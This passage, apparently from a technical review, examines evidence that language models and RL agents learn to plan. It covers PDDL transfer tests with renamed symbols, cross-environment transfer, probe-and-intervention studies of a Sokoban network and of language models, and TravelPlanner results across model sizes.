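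With a small penalty for each turn, a planner should therefore look when the key can break and try the near door when it can't. A model that always looks, or never does, has learned a habit. Switching correctly would be good evidence of planning if the model had trained only with breakable keys and was then told in the instructions that the new key was reusable. If it had trained with both kinds, it could have learned just to look whenever the instructions mention a fragile key.

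## Tests on unseen domains, renamed symbols and longer problems

A model that has learned to plan should be able to plan in tasks it never trained on, provided it knows the rules. Researchers test this by changing the layout, the solution length, the names, the rules or the whole environment after training. A habit learned in training can still work after some of these changes, so passing such a test isn't always evidence of planning.

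### Planning problems in PDDL

Many of these tests use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems. A domain file lists the actions. For each action it gives the preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and the effects. This domain file describes a corridor with two actions:

```
(define (domain corridor)
  (:predicates (at ?s) (next ?s ?t) (door ?s ?room)
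               (has-key) (open ?room))
  (:action walk
    :parameters (?from ?to)
    :precondition (and (at ?from) (next ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))
  (:action unlock
    :parameters (?s ?room)
    :precondition (and (at ?s) (door ?s ?room) (has-key))
    :effect (and (open ?room) (not (has-key)))))
```

Words that start with a question mark are placeholders. The last line means that unlocking a door opens it and uses up the key. A second file sets a particular problem:

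```
(define (problem escape)
  (:domain corridor)
  (:objects s0 s1 s2 closet outside)
  (:init (at s0) (has-key) (next s0 s1) (next s1 s2)
         (door s1 closet) (door s2 outside))
  (:goal (open outside)))
```

Anything missing from the `:init` list is false at the start. The plan `(walk s0 s1)`, `(walk s1 s2)`, `(unlock s2 outside)` reaches the goal. A validator, usually VAL, checks a plan by carrying out each action in turn. A classical planner, a program that searches for a plan, needs only these two files.

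### Which changes a habit can survive

Suppose a model has learned the habit of carrying the key to the door marked as the exit and unlocking it. The table lists five changes, roughly from mildest to most drastic.

| Change after training | Example | Does the habit still work? |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | The exit is behind the first door | Yes |
| Longer instance | The corridor has 30 squares | Yes |
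| Renamed symbols | `walk` becomes `a_0` and `has-key` becomes `p_3` | Only if the model can work out what each symbol does |
| Changed rule | The exit needs a red key from the closet | No |
| New domain | A crane stacks crates | No |

New and longer problems are weak tests because one method, which *GenePlan* (2026) calls a generalized plan, can often solve every problem in a domain. In Blocksworld, for example, a model can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) trained graph networks, which are not language models, with reinforcement learning and got nearly perfect general policies in six of ten planning domains.

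Failing the harder tests is ambiguous too. A model that can plan may still fail after a renaming because it misreads the new definitions.

### Ten training domains and two unseen ones

*On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) tested new instances, renamed symbols and new domains. The team fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, with 4,000 problems per domain split between training and validation. A classical planner supplied the solutions. The model read the PDDL domain and problem files and wrote the whole plan at once, with no reasoning.

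After three passes through the training data, the model wrote valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the same domains. It solved none of the 250 problems from each of two unseen domains, Rover and Briefcase. The table gives the percentage of valid plans for this model and for three variants of the training.

| Domain | Standard | Renamed symbols | Compact notation | Compact, with GRPO |
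|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floor-tile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Child-snack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| **Average** | **82.9** | **71.4** | **72.2** | **78.1** |
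| Rover and Briefcase (unseen) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The failed plans in the unseen domains had correct syntax and broke relatively few preconditions, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. So the model could often apply an unfamiliar action legally, but it couldn't choose actions that led to the goal.

For the renaming variant, Belcamino and colleagues replaced every name with a code such as `a_0`, and used different codes for each problem so that the model couldn't learn what a code meant. They increased the share of renamed problems during training and renamed all the test problems. They interpret the 11.5-point drop as a sign that the model relies on meaningful names. But nearly all of the drop comes from Maintenance. Across the other nine domains, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%.

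In most domains, the model could solve problems without familiar names if it had trained without them, but it still solved no problems in the unseen domains. A model would produce the same results if it had learned a separate strategy for each domain and could recognise the domain from the structure of its definitions.

The compact notation removes the step numbers, brackets and end marker from each plan, so `00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2) END` becomes `move truck1 depot1 depot2`. The average score fell with this notation, but only because of Blocksworld and Floor-tile. The average for the other eight domains rose slightly. The low Blocksworld score may be partly due to chance, because even with the standard notation the score there went from 96% to 50% and back to 90% over the three passes.

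### Reinforcement learning with a plan checker

The last variant used GRPO. It started from the compact-notation model after one pass of SFT, when 51.9% of its plans were valid. The model wrote three plans for each problem, and VAL's verdict set the reward:

- 1.0 for a valid plan that reaches the goal
- 0.1 for a legal plan that doesn't reach the goal
- −0.1 for a plan with an unmet precondition
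- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure

After half a pass of GRPO, 80.1% of the model's plans were valid. The standard model had reached 75.2% after two passes and 82.9% after three. GRPO therefore came close to the three-pass result with half as many passes in total, but each of its passes took about five times as long, so it saved no time. It also made no difference in the unseen domains.

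The small reward for legal plans may have had a large effect. Suppose all three attempts at a problem fail, one with a legal plan that doesn't reach the goal and two by violating a precondition. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the legal failure gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as a single success alongside two equally bad failures. On problems the model couldn't solve, training therefore encouraged legal plans that didn't reach the goal. This can't be the main reason for the zero score in the unseen domains, though, because the models trained only with SFT failed in the same way.

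This is strong evidence that one particular recipe doesn't produce planning that transfers, but weak evidence about reinforcement learning in stateful environments:

- **The model wrote each plan in a single turn.** It had no replies to show that it was going round in circles, and no room to reason. In the crafting world, written reasoning greatly improved success on new tasks.
- **GRPO came after SFT on the same ten domains.** The model already had methods that worked there, so it had little need to find a more general one.
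- **The groups were small.** If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of three contains a success 14% of the time, compared with 34% for a group of eight.
- **Each condition ran only once.** There were also just two unseen domains, and the results include no score for the model before fine-tuning.

The published settings list top-k sampling with k = 1, which would make the model pick the most likely token every time. The three attempts would then be practically identical, leaving almost no differences in reward for GRPO to use. Since the model did learn, the listed value may be a mistake.

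### Renaming what a model has already learned

Renaming lowers accuracy more when the model hasn't trained for it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an older 72-billion-parameter model on 40 Blocksworld problems and then on the same problems with meaningless names. The model solved 27 of the originals and 16 of the renamed versions, a large drop, though the sample is small. The shortest solutions were the same length in both versions, so the extra failures must come from how the model reads the problem.

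Rewards don't discourage this dependence on names. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) argue in *One Task, Many Interfaces* that an agent that reads each tool's description and an agent that relies on familiar names make the same calls in training and earn the same reward, so the difference appears only when the names change. In their tests, unfamiliar changes to the tools' presentation cut a trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25%. They recovered part of the loss by showing the model each task under two sets of names and penalising it for choosing differently.

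*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a way to test agents with renamed symbols. The prompt introduces the new names, and the environment returns an error if the agent uses the old ones, so the agent can't rely on names it has memorised.

### Transfer after training over many turns

Multi-turn reinforcement learning has produced more transfer than Belcamino and colleagues found, mostly to harder versions of the same task. Wang and Ammanabrolu saw such transfer in TextWorld. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks into easy and hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them before training. When they trained the model with GRPO on only the easy ALFWorld tasks, its success on the hard ones rose from 21.4% to 89.7%. In the crafting world, by contrast, a model pretrained only on short tasks solved no long ones.

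Xi and colleagues found much smaller gains when they tested models in environments they had not trained in. They trained a separate model in each of five environments and tested each model in all five. SearchQA is a question-answering task with a search engine, TextCraft is a crafting game, and BabyAI is a grid world with simple instructions. The last column averages the results of the four models trained in other environments.

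| Test environment | Before training | Trained in this environment | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6% | 86.5% | 32.5% |
| SearchQA | 31.2% | 46.1% | 31.1% |
| TextCraft | 33.6% | 80.9% | 37.8% |
| ALFWorld | 26.6% | 92.0% | 25.1% |
| BabyAI | 67.0% | 88.8% | 77.6% |

The average gain from training elsewhere is 3.4 points, and more than half of it comes from BabyAI. That environment lists the available actions on every turn, so a model new to it doesn't have to learn the commands. After training on BabyAI, however, the model's success on WebShop fell to 10.3%, which Xi and colleagues attribute to its dependence on the list. The biggest gain came from training on SearchQA, which raised success on WebShop to 47.1%. The model had learned to write better search queries, so this gain isn't evidence that it learned to plan.

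Training in one environment can also make a model worse in others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter model with some skill in four environments and trained it separately in each. Success rates fell in all twelve tests on other environments. Training on Sokoban or a simulated science laboratory did the least damage. The researchers suggest that these two environments demand more planning and more careful reading, but four environments are too few to establish this. Adding irrelevant details to the observations during training usually reduced the damage, so the model's reliance on the exact form of the text probably caused some of it.

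The most promising transfer results come from puzzles. In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three games and tested it on harder boards. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles out of the way so that one car can leave the board.

| Game | Training boards | Harder test boards | Before | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6×6, two boxes | 7×7, three boxes | 16.8% | 30.5% |
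| Rush Hour | 6×6, seven vehicles | 6×6, nine vehicles | 0.5% | 26.7% |
| Minesweeper | 6×6, seven mines | 7×7, ten mines | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The untrained model could hardly play Rush Hour, so nearly all of the trained model's skill on the crowded boards came from training on simpler ones. This is not strong evidence of planning, because a player can undo any slide and "move whatever is blocking the red car" is a useful habit at both sizes. The Sokoban result is harder to explain by recovery from wrong moves, though the untrained model already solved some of those boards. The skill seems not to carry over when the puzzles change more. The SPA model that Chen and colleagues trained on one-box puzzles solved only 0.9% of larger puzzles with two boxes. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), which describes the same method, gives the board sizes as 6×6 in training and 10×10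 in the test.

Wang and colleagues then tested their game-trained models in ALFWorld and WebShop. With GRPO, average success fell slightly, from 30.2% to 27.2% in ALFWorld and from 18.8% to 17.5% in WebShop. With an added process reward, it rose to 37.9% and 22.7%. A solver calculated the fewest moves needed to win from each position, and the process reward for each move was the amount by which it reduced that number. Rewarding progress move by move seems to teach something that carries over to other tasks.

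It's unclear what the model learned from Sokoban that helped it in WebShop. In one WebShop example, the untrained model bought a brown table when the customer wanted walnut. The model trained on Sokoban opened an unsuitable product, went back, searched again and selected walnut before buying. Wang and colleagues interpret this as planning discipline, but an ability to check requirements and recover from a bad choice would explain it equally well.

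Few studies change the rules after training, although this is one of the best tests of planning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) comes closest, using single-turn problems about moving objects, with solutions checked by automated tests. It reports that, after reinforcement learning, success rates were 60–70% on some new combinations of familiar motions, such as a box that both rotates and moves, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion.

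### Frontier models on PDDL problems

Much larger models can now solve PDDL problems that no language model could solve a few years ago. The usual benchmark was PlanBench, which turns PDDL problems into ordinary language. One of its domains, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames the objects and predicates (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps.

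In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) set a much harder test, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of more than 1,000 steps. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, then made a second version of each by replacing the names with random strings. The models could reason before answering but couldn't use tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem.

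| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but even the earlier scores show that the zero in Belcamino and colleagues' experiment isn't a general limit of language models. It may come from the small model, the lack of reasoning or the narrow training, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

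Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, so it may have used solutions from its training data. It never recognised the other four domains, but it still solved 134 of their problems with random names, compared with 141 with normal names. Recognising familiar puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

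However, these results don't show that the models search for plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table and rebuilt the stacks, a generalized plan that works for any number of blocks. The results also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training in reasoning, but the two models differ in other ways too.

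### Long solutions with almost no choices

A model can fail on longer problems even when they need hardly any planning. In *SokoBench* (2026), Monti, Nicolini and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and a box in between. The player only has to keep moving in the same direction. The model has to write all the moves at once, and its answer is correct only if it gives the exact number of moves.

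Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, which the researchers attribute mainly to counting errors. As with Sinha and colleagues' running totals, a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task.

A further experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini only had to describe the corridor in a PDDL problem file, and a classical planner then found the moves. This helped only modestly. Syntax errors occurred 7 times in 320 attempts, but the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. The planner solved the problem it received, so the remaining mistakes occurred because the model misread the map.

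The frontier models wrote plans of more than 200 steps, which also makes a general limit of 25 moves unlikely. PDDL gives every square or block its own name, whereas a SokoBench corridor is a long row of identical characters. A stateful environment would remove most of the difficulty, because a model that sees the board after every move can keep pushing until the box reaches the target, without counting or planning.

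## Searching the network for plans with probes and interventions

Transfer tests evaluate a model by what it writes. A model that handles the red key in the corridor may have compared two routes, or may be following a habit that the tester didn't think to rule out. Researchers can also look for the plan inside the network, where it could exist even if the model never writes it down.

### Reading a plan and testing whether the network uses it

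Each layer of a neural network represents the input as lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some fact from them. The usual kind, a linear probe, gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights learned from examples. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. To look for a plan in the corridor, a researcher could record a model's activations on square 0 in many attempts, then train a probe to predict what the model does four turns later.

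A probe can accurately predict a model's future moves even if the model doesn't plan. Suppose the model only has a habit of carrying the key to the marked exit. Its moves then follow from the map, so a probe that finds the exit's position in the activations can compute all of those moves itself. To check for this, researchers train a baseline probe on the raw observation. The activations add nothing to the prediction if the baseline is just as accurate. If the probe trained on activations is much more accurate, the network has done at least some of the computation that turns the map into future moves.

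Even then, the network may not use the result, because activations can contain information that does not affect the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes planning-compatible representations, which a probe can detect, from causally active planning sites, which require an intervention to identify.

In an intervention, a researcher changes the activations and checks whether behaviour changes too. One method adds w_k to the activations, which pushes them towards answer k. Another, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on a different input. In the corridor, a researcher could push the model's activations towards "unlock the near door" while the character is still on square 0, and see whether the character later stops at square 2. The researcher should also try a push of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance can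 change what a network does.

### A Sokoban network that plans

Bush and colleagues used probes and interventions to test their three conditions for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. Their agent is a recurrent network, not a language model, and it carries a memory from one move to the next. It learned Sokoban by reinforcement learning over 250 million moves, with no simulator or built-in search. Each of its three layers runs three times before every move, and each repetition is called a tick. Each layer's memory is laid out like the 8×8 board, with 32 numbers for every square.

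The researchers looked for two concepts that apply to single squares:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the player will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The directions can be drawn as arrows over the whole board to show the routes the player and the boxes will take. The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game ended.

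They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe that read only the network's 32 numbers for one square predicted both concepts far better than baseline probes that read the board itself. Adding the eight surrounding squares hardly helped this probe but greatly helped the baseline, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square. But the baseline saw at most nine squares, so beating it shows only that the network combined information from across the board, which isn't yet evidence of planning.

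The researchers then watched the arrows change from tick to tick. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that kept the corridor open. In other levels, the researchers put a wall across the route after the first move, and the arrows changed to go round it. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes still showed the old route.

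These are selected examples, mostly from boards designed to make the plans easy to see, but Bush and colleagues also measured the improvement over 1,000 games. When they kept the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows predicted the agent's later moves more accurately. During training, extra ticks began to help the agent solve more levels only once the arrows could be decoded well with the probes.

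To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" weights to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the probe's weights for an arrow pointing along the long route to the activations where that route begins. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. The table gives success rates on 200 levels of each type, with similarly sized random changes to the activations for comparison.

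| Layer changed | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results vary widely between the five sets of weights, so the difference for boxes in layer 1 is uncertain, but the difference in layer 3 is clear. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed to follow the new route, which suggests that the agent had formed a different plan and wasn't just reacting to a disturbance.

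The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from observing the arrows. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap by tracing how a similar network builds its routes. The network's learned weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode where each push moves a box, which is part of a world model. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker, but both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections responsible.

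Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network stores future moves in 59 of its 96 channels (a channel holds one number for each square). Erasing the information those 59 channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59.

The network evaluates routes crudely, in that it checks whether a route works more than it compares how good the routes are. The reward penalises every step, but the activations don't record how long a route is. The network usually picks shorter routes because they connect a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Checking whether a route works still counts as predicting consequences, because the network keeps or drops a route depending on where its moves lead.

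### What the Sokoban result leaves open

The Sokoban network shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning, not just habits, in a network with no explicit world model. The network's behaviour depends on the plans it forms, although nobody rewarded it for forming plans or showed it any.

It could still be true of language models trained in the usual way. The Sokoban network's memory is laid out like the board, so extending a route to the next square is a local operation that the same weights can perform everywhere. A language model receives the board as a string of symbols and has to infer which squares are neighbours. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a standard image-processing network, so the agent's design isn't essential. But they leave open whether the result extends to agents and environments in general.

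The language model in *RAGEN* also had far less practice, making at most 1,280 Sokoban moves per training round. At that rate, matching the recurrent network's 250 million moves would take about 195,000 rounds. A pretrained model may need far less practice because it has already learned something about puzzles. But a plan found in the network after reinforcement learning may then have been present beforehand, so researchers need to examine the base model too.

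### Future actions in a language model

Most of the causal evidence for planning inside language models comes from tests of whether they plan the words they will write. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that models able to plan a word such as *accountant* have internal features that represent it in advance and make them write *an* instead of *a*. When completing rhyming couplets, though, even the larger models tested seldom planned far ahead. Neither task involves changing the state of an environment.

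In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for sequences of future actions in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, without training it further. The model moved through grids of 7×7 to 15×15 squares, choosing one move at a time using a text map of the whole grid.

A decoder trained on 3,000 trajectories used the activations of three tokens to predict the next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones. With activations recorded just after the model wrote its reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66.49% of test cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its best result for getting all of the next five moves right was 7.3%, with activations recorded before the reasoning, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

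Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because moves through a grid often repeat. Before the reasoning, the same decoder got the next move right 41.5% of the time. If it simply predicted that move five times in a row, and each move had a 65% chance of repeating the one before, it would get all five right 7.4% of the time (0.415 × 0.65⁴) without decoding any plan beyond the first move. A decoder trained on the map itself would be a better baseline. The 66% figure is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems, since the written reasoning may already have named the next move.

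Arghal and colleagues checked whether the decoder was solving the grids itself. If it were, a larger decoder should have done better, but a two-layer decoder outperformed a four-layer one on activations taken after the reasoning.

The causal test gave little evidence of a plan in the places where one had been decoded with probes. The researchers patched in activations from versions of the grid in which the player or the goal had been moved. The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the action. Patching single layers at tokens like those used for decoding had no effect.

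### Legal moves and a better world model

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) looked for knowledge of the rules rather than of future actions. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with SFT on solutions to Blocksworld and a delivery puzzle, without reinforcement learning or an interactive environment. They then added possible next actions to partly finished plans and trained linear probes to classify each action as legal or illegal. The probes were almost perfect in the middle and later layers. Other probes predicted some facts about the state well, such as whether the robot's arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which.

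The probes worked well whether the model was trained on solutions from a classical planner or on random sequences of legal moves, but the probabilities it assigned to next actions differed. After training on planner solutions, it ranked every legal next action above every illegal one in only 9% of Blocksworld tests, compared with 80% after training on random sequences.

Knowing which moves are legal is weak evidence that a model can plan. A further test used problems with six blocks, though the models had trained on only three to five. The model trained on random moves wrote fully legal plans 72% of the time but never reached the goal, and the probes could still distinguish legal actions from illegal ones. Belcamino and colleagues' model similarly wrote legal but aimless plans in unseen domains. Emami and colleagues compared several kinds of training data but didn't test whether the information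 their probes read caused the model's choices.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to connecting probes with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to solve Rubik's Cubes. The model sees the scrambled cube once and then writes all its moves, so it has to keep track of the cube internally. The researchers first trained some models to predict the cube's colours after random moves. They then trained all the models on shortest solutions, and trained some further using GRPO, with a reward based on whether the model solved the cube.

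Before GRPO, probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the models that had learned to predict it than from the other models. The researchers then replaced the models' internal representation of the cube's state with that of another cube. The models that had learned to predict the state were more likely to choose a move that suited the substituted cube, so their choices depended more on that representation. On the standard 3×3×3 cube, GRPO raised their success rate by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the other models.

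Across 41 models with different amounts of preparation, those with more accurate probes gained more from GRPO. The correlation was 0.80 for the smaller 2×2×2 cube and 0.35 for the standard one. Excluding the least prepared models raised these to 0.94 and 0.84. More preparation could improve both the probes and the gains, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The intervention by Gupta and colleagues is good evidence that the models used a world model, but their probes decoded the current state of the cube, not a planned sequence of moves, and the task was single-turn.

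### Values that a model doesn't use

Besides predicting what an action will change, a planner has to judge whether the result is good. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such judgements in GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, without training the models. In a 5×5 grid, the model sees only the neighbouring squares, and the prompt records everything seen so far. The value of a move depends on the shortest route to the goal from the square it leads to, treating unseen squares as open. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from that click 40 times and averaging the rewards.

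Linear probes often identified the better action when the model chose a worse one. The table shows how often they did this and what happened when the researchers used them to steer the models.

| Model | Grid: model wrong, probe right | WebShop: model wrong, probe right | Grid success with steering | WebShop reward with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% | 14% → 30% | 0.473 → 0.501 |
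| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% | 58% → 64% | 0.417 → 0.458 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% | 59% → 68% | 0.358 → 0.452 |

In the grid, the reverse case, with the model right and the probe wrong, made up less than 2% of decisions.

Luo and colleagues compared the probes with simple rules. In the grid, the rule was to reduce the distance to the goal while ignoring obstacles. The probes did better than this rule where the model had to go around an obstacle, so they were using more than the direction of the goal. But the map was in the prompt, so the probe may have done part of the calculation itself. A probe trained on the map would be a stronger control for this than a simple rule.

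Pushing activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. The researchers therefore measured how activations changed when values did, for example when a square in the prompt changed from open to blocked. Steering with those changes worked more consistently, especially in later layers, and shuffled and random pushes of the same size did not reproduce the pattern. Evidently, the best direction for reading a value is not always the one that affects the choice.

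The gains in the table are less conclusive. The steering method used a probe trained on the correct values to choose which action to favour. The grid method also replaced moves into known obstacles with the legal move the probe rated highest. With only 100 test grids, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

A similar gap appears in games against other players. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, again without training them. In one game, the model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Probes estimated that strategy from the model's activations, and choosing the best reply to the estimate would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. When the researchers shifted the internal estimate towards a different strategy, the model's choices moved closer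 to those it would make against such an opponent in only about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%.

Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw game information, a stronger control than Luo and colleagues' simple rules. The predictor nearly matched the probes at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting past moves. It stayed near chance on quantities that required a more complex calculation, so the network must have done some of that calculation. But the opponent didn't react to the model's past choices, so the game didn't require planning ahead.

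A model can learn to value promising situations, and use those values to choose its next move, without planning a sequence of future moves. The gap between values and choices suggests that reinforcement learning could also raise success rates by teaching a model to act on judgements it already makes, but none of these experiments tested that.

### A test before and after reinforcement learning

No study appears to have applied all three parts of Bush and colleagues' test to a language model before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning. Text Sokoban would be a good environment for it because some wrong pushes can't be undone. Researchers would save the model before GRPO and at several points during training. They would also train a copy with SFT until it solved as many puzzles as the GRPO model, to separate the effect of GRPO from that of practice. The models would choose moves without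 written reasoning, since otherwise the plan could be in the text.

To look for plans, the researchers would show each version of the model the same boards and train probes on its activations to predict its later pushes. Probe scores could rise simply because a trained model behaves more predictably. To check for this, the researchers could train one control probe that reads only the board and another that predicts the trained model's pushes from the base model's activations. If either did as well as a probe on the trained model, the probe scores would not be evidence that GRPO had added a plan.

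To test whether the model evaluates its plans, researchers would put a wall across the decoded route and check whether a workable route replaced it before the next move. To test whether the plan influences the model's moves, they would push the activations towards a longer route and count only the puzzles the model then solved by that route, using random pushes of the same size for comparison. Since patching single layers had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B, they should change several layers together as well as one at a time.

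| Base model | After GRPO | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No plan found | Plan passes all three tests | GRPO produced planning |
| Plan readable, but changing it has little effect | Changing the plan changes the moves | GRPO taught the model to use its plans |
| Plan passes all three tests | Plan passes all three tests | The model could already plan |
| No plan found | No plan found, but success rises | Habits, better recovery or a plan the probes missed |

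The last result would be the hardest to interpret, because a probe can miss information that the activations contain. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe identified the contents of 39.1% of squares from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, while a small neural network identified 75.7% from the same activations.

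## Comparisons of model size and results on expert-level tasks

Researchers can also keep the training fixed and vary the size of the model. If small models can't learn to plan, larger models with the same training should outperform them on tasks that need planning, and no change in training should help the small models much.

Researchers sometimes use "expert-level" for the hardest tier of a training environment and sometimes for work that takes a skilled professional, such as repairing software from a command line. TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary, has easy, medium and hard tiers. One hard request is for a week in three Texan cities for two people on $5,000, with smoking allowed, no flights and preferably no shared rooms. Most adults could plan this trip in an afternoon, so a high score on the hard tier is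 little evidence that a model can do professional work.

### Why a model fails a hard task

Suppose a program stopped working at some point in its last 512 saved versions, and an agent has to find the version that broke it. An efficient agent tests the middle version, rules out half the candidates and repeats, which takes nine tests. An agent can fail at this task for at least four reasons.

| Cause | What happens | What would help |
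|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | It doesn't know the command that restores an old version | A manual |
| Unreliable execution | It types the wrong version number on the seventh test | Checking each command |
| Limited context | It forgets which versions it has tested | A file of notes |
| Weak planning | It tests every version in order and runs out of time | A better choice of what to test |

Knowledge can also replace planning. Git, the usual program for saving versions, has a built-in command for this search, so an agent that knows the command doesn't have to work out the method. Larger models tend to know more, and Sinha and colleagues found that they carry out a supplied plan for longer. A larger model may therefore succeed more often without planning any better.

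The software around a model can cause failures that look like bad planning. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which the agent was supposed to summarise its history whenever its context filled up. Because of a mismatch in the settings, 98.3% of the full summaries failed and the agent kept only a fragment. It then repeated work it had finished, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30.

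It is hard to separate the length of a task from its difficulty. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to do so in *UltraHorizon*, using a grid game where the agent has to discover what each symbol does. Scores fell as they raised the number of symbols from one to five. But each new symbol also added a rule to work out, so the games got harder as well as longer.

### Three sizes of model on TravelPlanner

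The most useful size comparison is by Wu, Sun and colleagues (March 2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger model, then trained it with GRPO on 1,000 other requests. An itinerary succeeds only if it passes every check. Some checks are common sense, such as not repeating a restaurant, and others come from the request, such as the budget.

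The comparison covers four rewards. The dense reward is the share of checks passed plus bonuses for passing whole groups of checks. The second reward keeps only the bonuses, and the third rewards only complete success. The staged reward starts as the dense reward and ends by rewarding only complete success. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test requests.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
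|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| SFT | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO with dense reward | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO with bonuses only | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO with complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
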